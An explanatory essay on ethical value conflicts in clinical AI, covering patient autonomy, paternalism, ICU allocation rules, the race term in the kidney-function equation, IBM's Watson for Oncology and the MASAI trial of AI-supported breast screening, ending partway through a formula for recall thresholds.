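# Ethical value conflicts in clinical AI: patient autonomy, paternalism and the allocation of care

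## Autonomy, paternalism and fair shares, and how a clinical tool takes sides among them

Clinical AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of surviving an operation, or recommends what to do next. Hospitals, insurers and health services use it to rank treatments, choose which patients to call back for more tests, flag patients who may be close to death or at risk of suicide, and decide who gets care first when there isn't enough for everyone. Patients also ask medical questions of chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in ordinary language.

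People can agree that a clinical tool's prediction is correct and still disagree about what to do, though much of the argument about these tools concerns accuracy. Suppose a drug adds four months of life but leaves the patient nauseous for most of that time. Some people would take it and others would not, and an exact prediction of the added time does not help them choose. Allocation raises a similar problem, because an intensive care bed given to one patient is unavailable to another. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, who should benefit and who should go without, and the people who build and install a tool make part of that decision before the patient arrives.

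### Four principles without a ranking

The usual vocabulary for such disputes comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy means letting competent patients, those able to understand and weigh a choice, decide about their own care by their own values. Beneficence is the duty to promote a patient's good, and nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harming them. Justice is the duty to treat patients fairly, including when allocating scarce care.

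Beauchamp leaned towards judging acts by their consequences and Childress towards a theory of duties. They agreed on the principles anyway, but could not convincingly rank them. Each principle is "prima facie" binding, meaning that it holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it in the case at hand. Critics have often read their book as ranking autonomy first. Beauchamp and Childress reject that reading and point to their own examples of quarantine, which restricts liberty to protect public health, and of warnings that break a patient's confidence to protect someone in danger.

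They offer specification and balancing in place of a ranking. Specifying a principle means narrowing it until it fits a type of case, so that "respect autonomy" becomes, say, "do not operate on a competent adult who refuses". Balancing means weighing the principles that still conflict. Some critics think principles this broad are too vague to guide anyone. That complaint seems overstated for a doctor at a bedside, who can weigh the principles afresh each time, but it has more force for software. *Medical ethics*, a short introduction to the four principles for readers of the *BMJ*, concedes that they "do not provide ordered rules". The designer of a scoring formula needs such rules, because the designer has to fix the weights in advance and the same weights then apply to everyone.

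### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is acting for a person's good against or without their wishes. It is soft when the person has impaired capacity or is poorly informed, and hard otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) retells John Stuart Mill's example of the soft kind, in which a man about to step onto a damaged bridge cannot understand a shouted warning. A passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him.

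An example of hard paternalism is a doctor giving a blood transfusion to a competent adult who understands that she will probably die without it and has refused it. British law allows competent adults to refuse even life-saving treatment, as Parker (2025) notes in *Moral craft*, a paper on how health professionals work through conflicts of value.

Philosophers disagree about whether hard paternalism is ever justified. According to *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all of them would require at least a substantial and preventable harm, a strong likelihood of preventing it, benefits that outweigh the risks, and the least restrictive means available. The entry adds that patients differ over what counts as a benefit, and that where their views are reasonable, a doctor cannot define benefit without asking them. A clinical tool with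 one fixed measure of benefit does not take those views into account.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) argues that a designer must choose a criterion for ranking treatments, such as length of life, and may leave out what a particular patient cares about most. It calls the result "machine paternalism". Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, extends this criticism to systems that steer people by how they order options, set defaults and place emphasis.

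It seems more accurate to say that people can act paternalistically by using a tool that ranks options, especially when they present its ranking as plain medical fact, than to call the tool itself paternalistic. The encyclopedia's analysis of paternalism requires an interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, by someone who acts only because they believe it will do that person good. A ranked list barely interferes, because the patient can still choose the option at the bottom. Software has no beliefs about anyone's welfare, so it does not meet the last condition, and Hofmann grants that this paternalism involves no father figure. If people are the source of the paternalism, the remedy is also more ordinary. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* leaves it largely to doctors, who can tell patients what a tool maximises and ask what matters to them. This works only where the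 doctor knows what the tool maximises and has time for the conversation.

### One bed and three patients

Respect for autonomy gives little help in deciding which of three people should get the same bed. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a toolkit for neurosurgeons, warns that the four principles may not give enough guidance in such conditions and need to be supplemented with more specific criteria. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) groups allocation principles into four categories: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefits, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness.

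The criteria can lead to very different choices. In an invented case, one intensive care bed is free and the doctors completely trust the following estimates.

| Patient | Age | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain in survival | Years ahead if they survive | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 58 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 25 | 5.0 |
| Ben | 24 | 80% | 95% | 15 points | 55 | 8.25 |
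| Carla | 80 | 40% | 85% | 45 points | 8 | 3.6 |

A rule of need gives the bed to the patient at greatest risk without treatment, here Ana, though she will probably die even with it. A rule of utility, in the sense used for allocation, gives it to the patient who will do best with it, here Ben, though he would probably live without it. A rule of benefit gives it to the patient for whom it makes the most difference, here Carla.

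The neurosurgeons' toolkit points out that maximising benefit still leaves open whether to count lives or years of life, even though it looks like the obvious choice because it uses both columns. Counting years instead of lives moves Carla from first place to last and gives Ben the bed, although nothing about the patients has changed.

Giving priority to the worst off is just as ambiguous, because it favors Ana if the worst off are those closest to death and Ben if they are those who have lived the fewest years.

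Equal chances would mean a lottery in which each patient has one chance in three of getting the bed. If Carla gets it, the doctors can expect 1.75 survivors among the three, compared with 1.50 if Ana does and 1.45 if Ben does. A lottery averages about 1.57, nearly 0.2 fewer than choosing Carla. When the patients' prospects are alike, a lottery does not reduce the expected number of survivors, and a widely cited set of COVID-19 recommendations called for random allocation in that case, as *Lottery or Triage?* recounts. Lotteries for health care are rare, though Oregon once held one for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme. *Emergency department triage* describes a more familiar version of equality, first come, first served, and distinguishes an equal share of care from a fair one.

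Persad and colleagues conclude that no single allocation principle is sufficient and that a workable system must combine several, though not all. As *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports, they reject waiting lists because these favour the well-off and invite corruption, and they reject treating the sickest first because it ignores prognosis and neglects people who may be sicker later. Other ethicists disagree on both points. For organ transplants, *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* excludes social usefulness because all patients have equal moral worth, and uses equal treatment to rule out criteria such as sex, ethnicity and income. This leaves the conflict between helping the worst off and doing the most good.

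### Why more facts would not settle it

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, with no single correct ranking for every case. People easily confuse it with relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the attitudes of a culture or group. A pluralist can hold that autonomy and relief from suffering matter everywhere, even if some people disagree, while denying that there is one correct way to trade them off. Beauchamp and Childress, for example, regard their principles as part of a universal morality but refuse to rank them.

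Pluralism also differs from being unsure of the facts. Parker describes a hypothetical patient, Rachel, whose mother died young of breast cancer and who wants a genetic test. Her identical twin, Michelle, is adamant that she does not want to know her own risk, but any test on Rachel is also a test on Michelle. A more accurate test would not help, because it would override Michelle's wish more completely. Parker expects that Rachel would get her test in practice, but thinks an ethical difficulty would remain.

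Parker looks at how people actually choose to argue that a choice between values with no common measure need not be arbitrary. He describes a religious woman, a composite of real cases, who believes abortion is wrong and already cares for a child with a severe developmental disorder. Her second pregnancy is affected too. After long and painful reflection she ends it because she does not think she could care well for two such children, and she feels both regret and confidence that she chose rightly. For disagreements within a medical team, Parker cites a proposal by the ethicists Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu to let a lawful decision about a gravely ill child's treatment go ahead if at least one clinician who knows the case would endorse it after proper reflection, even when colleagues disagree.

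These examples show that people can reason carefully without a master value, but not that careful reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusion. Another woman in the same position might reason just as carefully and decide to carry the pregnancy to term. This is a problem for the design of a clinical tool, because a single recommendation can match only one of the two women's decisions.

### Where values get into a tool

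The equation for estimating kidney function is a useful example because it is short enough to inspect. Directly measuring how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood is burdensome, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), helps them diagnose kidney disease, set drug doses and decide who may receive or donate a kidney. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) use the equation to show how many unstated choices go into a simple formula.

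Most participants in the original studies that supplied the training data were Black or White, so nobody knew how well the equation worked for other groups. The developers then chose closeness to the measured filtration rate as the target, which is the quantity a tool is built to predict or maximise. They also had to decide how to score closeness and how much error to accept.

The fiercest argument was over using race as an input. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for age, sex and race, with race recorded only as Black or non-Black. The race term brought estimates closer to measured kidney function, but it also raised them for Black patients. This made their kidneys look healthier and could delay their eligibility for a transplant. In 2020, major hospitals began to challenge the term, citing delayed transplants and the treatment of race as a biological trait. A national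 task force later recommended a new equation, refitted without race, to balance accuracy and equity.

The two sides could have agreed on every accuracy figure and still disagreed about the equation. Removing race also doesn't help in every use. A lower estimate brings a patient closer to a transplant, but it can also mean a smaller dose of a drug, or none, and it can rule someone out as a donor.

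Those effects all depend on a threshold, the score above or below which something happens. Where to put it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm (the formula is given under breast screening). Two other choices remain. One is the default, which is what happens if nobody intervenes. A hospital can order a follow-up test automatically unless the doctor cancels it, or wait for the doctor to ask. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better choices, argue that any arrangement of options makes people likelier to choose some of them, so somebody has to pick an arrangement. The other choice is how to present the results. "Nine in ten survive" and "one in ten die" report the same result, but patients may respond to them differently.

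Yu and colleagues remark that the kidney equation could hardly count as AI. The same is true of several other tools discussed as AI, including the score that ranks British patients for donor livers. These are ordinary statistical models, but they raise the same ethical problem as AI, because somebody chose the target, inputs and cut-off, and patients live with the results. Those choices are harder to find in an LLM, and nobody can remove the influence of race from billions of parameters the way anyone can delete a race term from a printed equation.

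Values enter an LLM's answers when its developers choose the text it learns from, when they tune it on the judgments of hired raters, and when a user writes the prompt. About 40 contractors did the rating work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, considers rater feedback a deeper ethical turning point than biased data.

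To show that last step, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, in May 2024, the case of a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test, below the American reference value of 10 but above the 7 used in many other countries. He had a bone age of 15 and no known mutation or other cause of short stature. The model, acting as his endocrinologist, wrote to the insurer urging treatment as soon as possible. Acting as the insurer's representative, it refused the request, finding no clear medical necessity. Acting as the boy's parents, it wrote him an affectionate letter against treatment. The first letter cited his bone age as evidence that the window for treatment was closing, while the second cited it as a sign of normal growth.

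The prompts told the "doctor" to request approval and the "parents" to discourage their son, which settled two of the three conclusions in advance. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-4 would recommend without those instructions, though it is good evidence that one model can write a fluent medical case for whichever party is using it.

### Separating the odds from what they are worth

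The dispute over the boy is partly factual, because experts disagree about which hormone level counts as a deficiency. Yu and colleagues think it is at least as much about whether a small gain in height is worth the trouble and the risk. Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, separates these questions of fact and value. The analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, estimates the probability of each outcome, and assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it matters to the person concerned. ("Utility" has a different meaning in the allocation rule that favours Ben.) An option's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, and the analysis favours the option with the highest total.

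Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring rare side effects, that treatment offers a 40% chance of an extra 2 centimetres. The boy values the extra height at 10 points and counts two years of daily injections as a loss of 2. His total is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, which favours treatment over doing nothing, which scores 0. His doctor agrees about the 40% chance and the loss of 2 points for the injections, but values the height at only 3 points. The doctor's total is 0.4 × 3 − 2 = −0.8, which favours doing nothing.

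One simple way to get these numbers is to ask people to rate a state of health from 1 to 10, but this leaves out uncertainty. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living some years in impaired health for certain and a gamble that gives the same years in normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If that happens at 0.85, the impaired state has a utility of 0.85, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. In the time trade-off, a person says how much life they would give up for better health. If they find ten years in the impaired state as good as eight healthy ones, its utility is 0.8.

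The two methods can give different results. Someone who dreads any risk of death will refuse the gamble until p is very high, so the gamble rates the impaired state as better than that person finds it. Answers also shift with the wording of the question. A pluralist may object more fundamentally that comfort, independence and length of life do not belong on one scale. Decision analysts can fairly reply that the number only reflects which trades this person would make, and that people facing treatment have to make some trade.

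That reply is much weaker when the utilities are someone else's. Interviewing every patient takes time, so analysts often use averages from population surveys, which may be far from a patient's own utilities. The boy who wants his 2 centimetres would get a recommendation that suits the typical respondent.

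## Watson for Oncology: ranking cancer treatments for patients who want different things

Watson for Oncology, now defunct, was a program that IBM sold to hospitals from about 2014 to recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The sale closed that June, and the new company's listed product lines do not include Watson for Oncology (Becker's Hospital Review, *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data, assets*). Ethicists kept writing about the program because it gave one ranked list to patients who might want different things from treatment.

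### From a patient's chart to a coloured list

The software extracted a patient's age, sex, type and stage of cancer, family history, other illnesses and test results from the medical record. The doctor checked these and added anything missing. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 cases, lists the clinical data doctors entered, including symptoms, performance status (how well the patient copes with daily activities), scans, pathology, laboratory results and earlier treatment. The list does not mention what the patient hoped to get from treatment.

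The doctor got back a list of treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for those to consider and red for not recommended. According to a description quoted in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), the software ranked the options by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives after treatment without signs of the cancer. Doctors could also open supporting articles and information on side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, but on this description the side effects did not change the ranking.

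An investigation by the health news site STAT, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a New York hospital. They told the software how to treat patients with given characteristics. It searched the literature only for reading matter to accompany the advice. Its training used the treatments that the hospital's doctors preferred, not outcomes such as which patients had lived longer, although the description suggests a program that compared survival figures and picked the best treatment.

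STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers decide what the software should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cures such patients. Another was more chemotherapy, with radiation. The radiation oncologist complained that nobody could know which option belonged in green without a trial, but the group still had to assign the colours.

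Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. A doctor who prefers surgery to more chemotherapy is judging both what will probably happen and whether that outcome is worth going through the treatment. Seidman's argument is a fair defence of the hospital's medical knowledge, but it covers only the first judgment, and Watson's green label does not distinguish between the two.

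The program's public reputation suffered more from doubts about safety. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations." The slides attributed these largely to training on a small number of invented cases, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. IBM disputed the account, and Morris (2018) notes that no patients were harmed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the examples came from system testing, not advice given to real patients (Advisory Board, 2018). Better training could have fixed those errors without changing whose preferences the list reflected.

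### Agreement with the doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, meaning how often its advice matched that of a hospital's own specialists. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports one such study, of all 182 lung cancer inpatients who had their first cancer treatment at a large teaching hospital in Changsha between September and December 2017. The software did not support 33 cases. A senior doctor entered the details of the other 149 without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and two other doctors compared the output with what the hospital's team of specialists had done.

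A case counted as consistent if the software showed the treatment given in green or amber. Of the 149 cases, 98 (65.8%) were consistent, but only 63 (42% of all cases) matched a green option. In 44 cases the hospital had given a treatment that the software marked red, and in 7 it had given one that was not on the list.

In 34 of the 51 cases of disagreement, the hospital had given chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, while the software recommended giving them together. Liu and colleagues explain that their patients often could not tolerate both at once. In another 7 cases, the hospital had used two Chinese drugs in place of the usual ones. If the software had listed these alternatives in green or amber, agreement would have risen to 93.2%.

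Other hospitals reported concordance from about 33% in Denmark to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Doctors' similarity to Watson's New York trainers may explain part of this range. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, one of three breast cancer experts had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Her choices matched Watson's green options most often, 84% of the time compared with 75%, though the gap could easily be due to chance. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that high concordance can show at most that a program is no worse than the experts it agrees with. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of such tools for tumours, reports the same measure, agreement with specialist teams, for several other products.

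None of these figures measures whether the advice suited the patients. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine two people, Hal and Sal, who are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them six more months, with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing in particular to wait for. Sal's daughter is expecting a baby in six months, and Sal wants to be there.

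Suppose Sal and Hal have identical charts, so the software recommends chemotherapy for both. If the hospital's tumour board (the specialists who meet to plan treatment) does the same, concordance is 100%, but Hal has received bad advice. If the board instead asks what each of them wants and recommends chemotherapy only for Sal, its better advice to Hal lowers concordance to 50%.

Something like this may have happened in Changsha, where doctors may have been following the wishes of some of the 51 "inconsistent" patients. Liu and colleagues list patients' preferences, along with prices and insurance, among the reasons for disagreement, but they do not count the cases.

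### McDougall's argument

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall uses the program as her main example in an argument about shared decision-making, where the clinician supplies the evidence and the patient supplies the goals. The argument starts from the fact that ranking treatments requires a goal. For example, suppose a hypothetical treatment A gives twelve months of life, eight of them spent feeling ill, and treatment B gives nine months, two of them spent feeling ill. A ranks first if the goal is to live longer, but B ranks first if the goal is time spent feeling well, because it gives seven good months rather than four.

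Her next premise is that the system's goal was fixed and covert. The goal does seem to have been fixed. Hospitals could adapt the software to local guidelines and drug supplies, but that adjusted it to a country, not to a patient. It is less obvious that the goal was covert, since a doctor could see the survival figures on the screen. The better evidence for this comes from STAT, which reported that the medical director of thoracic oncology (the treatment of chest cancers) at a Florida hospital said staff described the program to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Patients who heard this had no reason to ask about the preferences of a few doctors in New York.

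McDougall's argument also assumes that patients reasonably differ over how much comfort to give up for a longer life, as Hal and Sal do. Hardly anyone disputes this. She concludes that fixed and hidden value judgments risk shifting care back towards paternalism.

The size of this risk depended on the hospital. STAT reported that at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. A New York doctor's view of what is worth enduring could therefore determine a patient's treatment there. Many patients may well still have been better off, because the alternative was treatment by generalists with little cancer training. At a South Korean hospital, by contrast, doctors gave patients a printed packet of possible treatments and articles, and the head of the program said patients could use it to disagree with their doctor.

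McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design, in which the patient's goals change how the tool ranks the options. In a very simple version, the patient would say how much a month of feeling ill is worth compared with a good month. If the answer is *v*, treatment A scores 4 + 8*v* and treatment B scores 7 + 2*v*. The scores are equal when *v* is 0.5, so a patient who says 0.8 would see A ranked first (10.4 against 8.6), and one who says 0.2 would see B first (7.4 against 5.6). The equivalent in screening would be to let the patient set the threshold for further tests. McDougall also hopes that such a tool would prompt people to think about their values before they choose, so that AI could support shared decisions better than a consultation without it.

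### Advice, decisions and defaults

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, missed the potential of large datasets for personalised medicine, and failed to distinguish giving advice from making decisions. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) answered that she saw opportunities as well as risks and was not predicting a technological apocalypse.

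The complaint about machine learning is weak, because somebody has to choose a goal whichever technique the software uses. The point about personalised medicine is stronger, but it confuses two meanings of "personal". More data about Hal's tumour and genes could improve predictions of what chemotherapy would do to him without showing whether he would want it.

The argument depends mostly on the distinction between advice and decision, because the doctor and patient remain free to ignore a program that only advises. In a later chapter, however, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela concede a good deal to McDougall. They describe a continuum of uses, from giving the software very little influence to giving it full control, and warn that IBM's choice of disease-free survival made one contested goal the default. They also object to doctors who justify a treatment by saying that Watson recommends it,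 since a patient can challenge a doctor in the room but not an algorithm. By then the two sides mostly agree about the danger but differ over how much of it to blame on the design.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes try to make the disagreement more precise. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which is roughly making up your own mind in light of your own values, and practical autonomy, which is being able to act on what you decide. They argue that the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy. Hal, for instance, could see a green label and conclude that there is nothing to think about. They also argue that the way Watson produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. If the trainers never used a treatment, it might not appear on the list, so a patient who would have wanted it may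 never get to choose it.

Debrabander and Mertes also propose measuring the effect with value-congruence, which is how well the treatment a patient ends up with matches what that patient said mattered. Researchers use this measure to test patient decision aids (leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments). Suppose 60 of 100 patients mainly want to live longer and 40 mainly want comfort. If the software and the tumour board both recommend the harshest treatment for everyone, and everyone accepts it, concordance is 100% but value-congruence is 60%. Debrabander and Mertes collected no data of their own, so they did not test the proposal.

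Value-congruence is a much better test than concordance, but it does not measure whether the patient made the decision. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years, picks a treatment without discussing it and says "trust me". He happens to be right, so value-congruence would be perfect, but he has still taken a decision that belonged to the patient. Researchers would also have to ask patients whether they understood the choice and felt free to make it.

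Debrabander and Mertes place McDougall's idea of value-flexibility within value-sensitive design, an older method for building human values into technology. The method combines conceptual work on what a value means, empirical work on how a technology affects people, and technical work on the product itself. They use Pugh's account for the conceptual part and value-congruence for the empirical part, and they point to technical options for building autonomy into the software. A team could follow this method and consult patients for years, yet still release a tool with a fixed ranking, because value-sensitive design is a way of working and value-flexibility is a feature of the finished tool.

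### Alice and the birth of her granddaughter

Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that a flexible ranking would be enough. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live, and she wants to be alive for her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy. His algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, and nobody can explain why. Bob does know that the algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and that its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgment.

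It would be premature to conclude that the algorithm has the wrong goal for Alice and that Bob should ignore it, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, palliative care would give Alice five months at a quality of life of 0.8, where 1 is full health, for a score of 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 quality-adjusted months. The algorithm would recommend palliative care under each of the following three forecasts for chemotherapy.

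| Forecast with chemotherapy | Quality | Score | Does palliative care suit Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, mild discomfort | 0.7 | 3.85 | Yes, she would miss the birth anyway |
| 7 months, moderate discomfort | 0.55 | 3.85 | No, she would accept this to see the birth |
| 12 months, severe discomfort | 0.3 | 3.6 | Only if she could not bear that much suffering |

The target and the recommendation are the same in every row, but whether the advice suits Alice depends on the forecast behind it, which Bob cannot see. He may put her through chemotherapy for nothing if he overrides the algorithm because its goal differs from hers, but if he defers to it, she may miss a birth she could have attended.

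A tool that maximised average survival could also rank the wrong treatment first for Alice, even though that goal sounds closer to hers. Suppose one treatment offered a 30% chance of 24 months and a 70% chance of only 2. Its average is 8.6 months, so the tool would rank it above a treatment that reliably gave 7 months, which is the one Alice should take.

The simple version of a value-flexible tool, with *v*, could not help Alice, because it treats every good month alike, and for her the sixth month matters far more than the eighth. Muralidharan and colleagues think the problem is general, because a questionnaire that covered every such milestone would be too long to use, and a short standard one would miss many of them. Patients' wishes also change, for example when a patient who did not want six more months learns that her daughter is pregnant.

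These are good objections to questionnaires, but they seem less damaging to the basic idea. Somebody would still have to ask Alice what she is hoping for, but she could answer with just a date, because a survival model can usually estimate the chance of being alive on any given date. She could also tell a chatbot about the birth in her own words, and researchers have begun to measure how much such statements change a language model's advice.

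Muralidharan and colleagues instead propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. A second program, built on a large language model, would write an argument for the recommendation, including what a patient would have to value to accept it. For Alice, the argument might be that six more months are not worth moderate discomfort. Bob would check the medical claims, Alice would answer that the extra months are worth it to her, and they would choose chemotherapy.

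The argument need not reflect how the original algorithm reached its answer. Muralidharan and colleagues defend this with another version of the Hal example, in which the algorithm recommends palliative care partly because Hal plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. A faithful explanation might lead him to reject advice that suits him for other reasons, so they think a sound argument that the algorithm never used would serve him better.

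This works for Hal because the sound argument is available. Alice's case is riskier. Suppose the algorithm had detected signs that she would die before the birth even with chemotherapy, as in the top row of the table, but the second program wrote a plausible argument that fits the middle row. Alice would then reject advice that was right for her. Bob is supposed to catch such mistakes, but if he could reliably tell which row applied, he would have little need for the algorithm.

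Alice most needs a forecast of how likely she is to reach the birth with each treatment and how she would probably feel. Muralidharan and colleagues consider limiting AI to medical facts of this kind. They reply that Watson was already making value-laden recommendations and that the practice was unlikely to stop, but that prediction is not a reason to build tools that way. They add that someone would still need to understand why a forecast is sound. That is true, but researchers can at least check a forecast against what happens to patients.

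The European project 4D PICTURE is taking roughly this route for breast cancer, prostate cancer and melanoma. Its models are meant to predict survival and aspects of quality of life, such as side effects and sexual well-being, for each treatment option. Bak, Hartman and colleagues are part of the project and study its ethics. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, they say that most current tools still take no account of individual preferences.

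Bak and colleagues also warn that forecasts can steer people. Developers choose which kind of survival to predict, and the layout of the options affects what patients pick. For example, monitoring is a good option for some slow-growing prostate cancers because treatment often causes complications. But if a screen shows monitoring next to two treatments, people tend to divide their attention equally among the three, so monitoring gets only a third. They suggest that the design might have patients first decide between monitoring and treatment, and only then choose a treatment.

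## Breast cancer screening with AI: who decides how much risk calls for more tests

Unlike people choosing a cancer treatment, who already know they are ill, women who attend breast screening mostly feel well, and screening finds cancer in only about five or six of every thousand. Radiologists look at each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and either clear her or recall her for further tests, which may include a biopsy. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among its harms. A missed cancer has time to grow. No way of reading mammograms avoids both mistakes, so every programme accepts some number of false alarms for each cancer it finds, even if it has never stated that number.

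### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång and her team therefore ran a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, MASAI, in which AI helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

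The commercial software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as "extra high risk", and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The table covers the women in the AI group whose scores Lång and colleagues had analysed when they did an early safety check.

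| AI score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Share with a cancer found | Radiologists reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.5% | One |
| 10, not flagged | 2,385 | 72 | 3.0% | Two |
| 10, flagged as extra high risk | 490 | 136 | 27.8% | Two |

A score of 9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of cancer. The table also shows that setting the cut-off between one reader and two involves a value judgment. Adding a second reader for women who scored 8 or 9 would have meant 6,351 more readings, about 14% more work, and might have caught a few more cancers.

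Radiologists decided whom to recall. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women the software flagged as extra high risk, despite their instructions. But they saw the risk score before deciding, and Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing it would help them raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones. The AI therefore affected how suspicious a mammogram had to look before a radiologist acted on it.

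### What the trial found

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

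| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. This is strong evidence that their method saves work without making screening less accurate. The evidence that it prevents interval cancers is much weaker. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference.

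The trial's designers decided in advance to count AI as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They chose that margin with the saving in workload in mind, so it also involves a value judgment. At the rates in the table, a 20% rise would mean one more interval cancer for roughly every 2,800 women. Reading those women's mammograms with AI would save about 2,600 readings, or 52 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. The estimated rate of interval cancers was lower with AI, so nobody had to defend that trade-off, but a patient might have set a stricter limit.

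The results also depend on how a programme uses the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to where the operator sets the threshold and how radiologists settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre.

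### The formula for a threshold

Decision analysis offers a way to work out where the threshold for recall should be. Let *p* be the probability that a woman has cancer. Let *B* be the benefit of a follow-up she needs, which is the same as the harm of missing her cancer, and let *H* be the harm of a follow-up she doesn't need. Recalling her brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worth doing when

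*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

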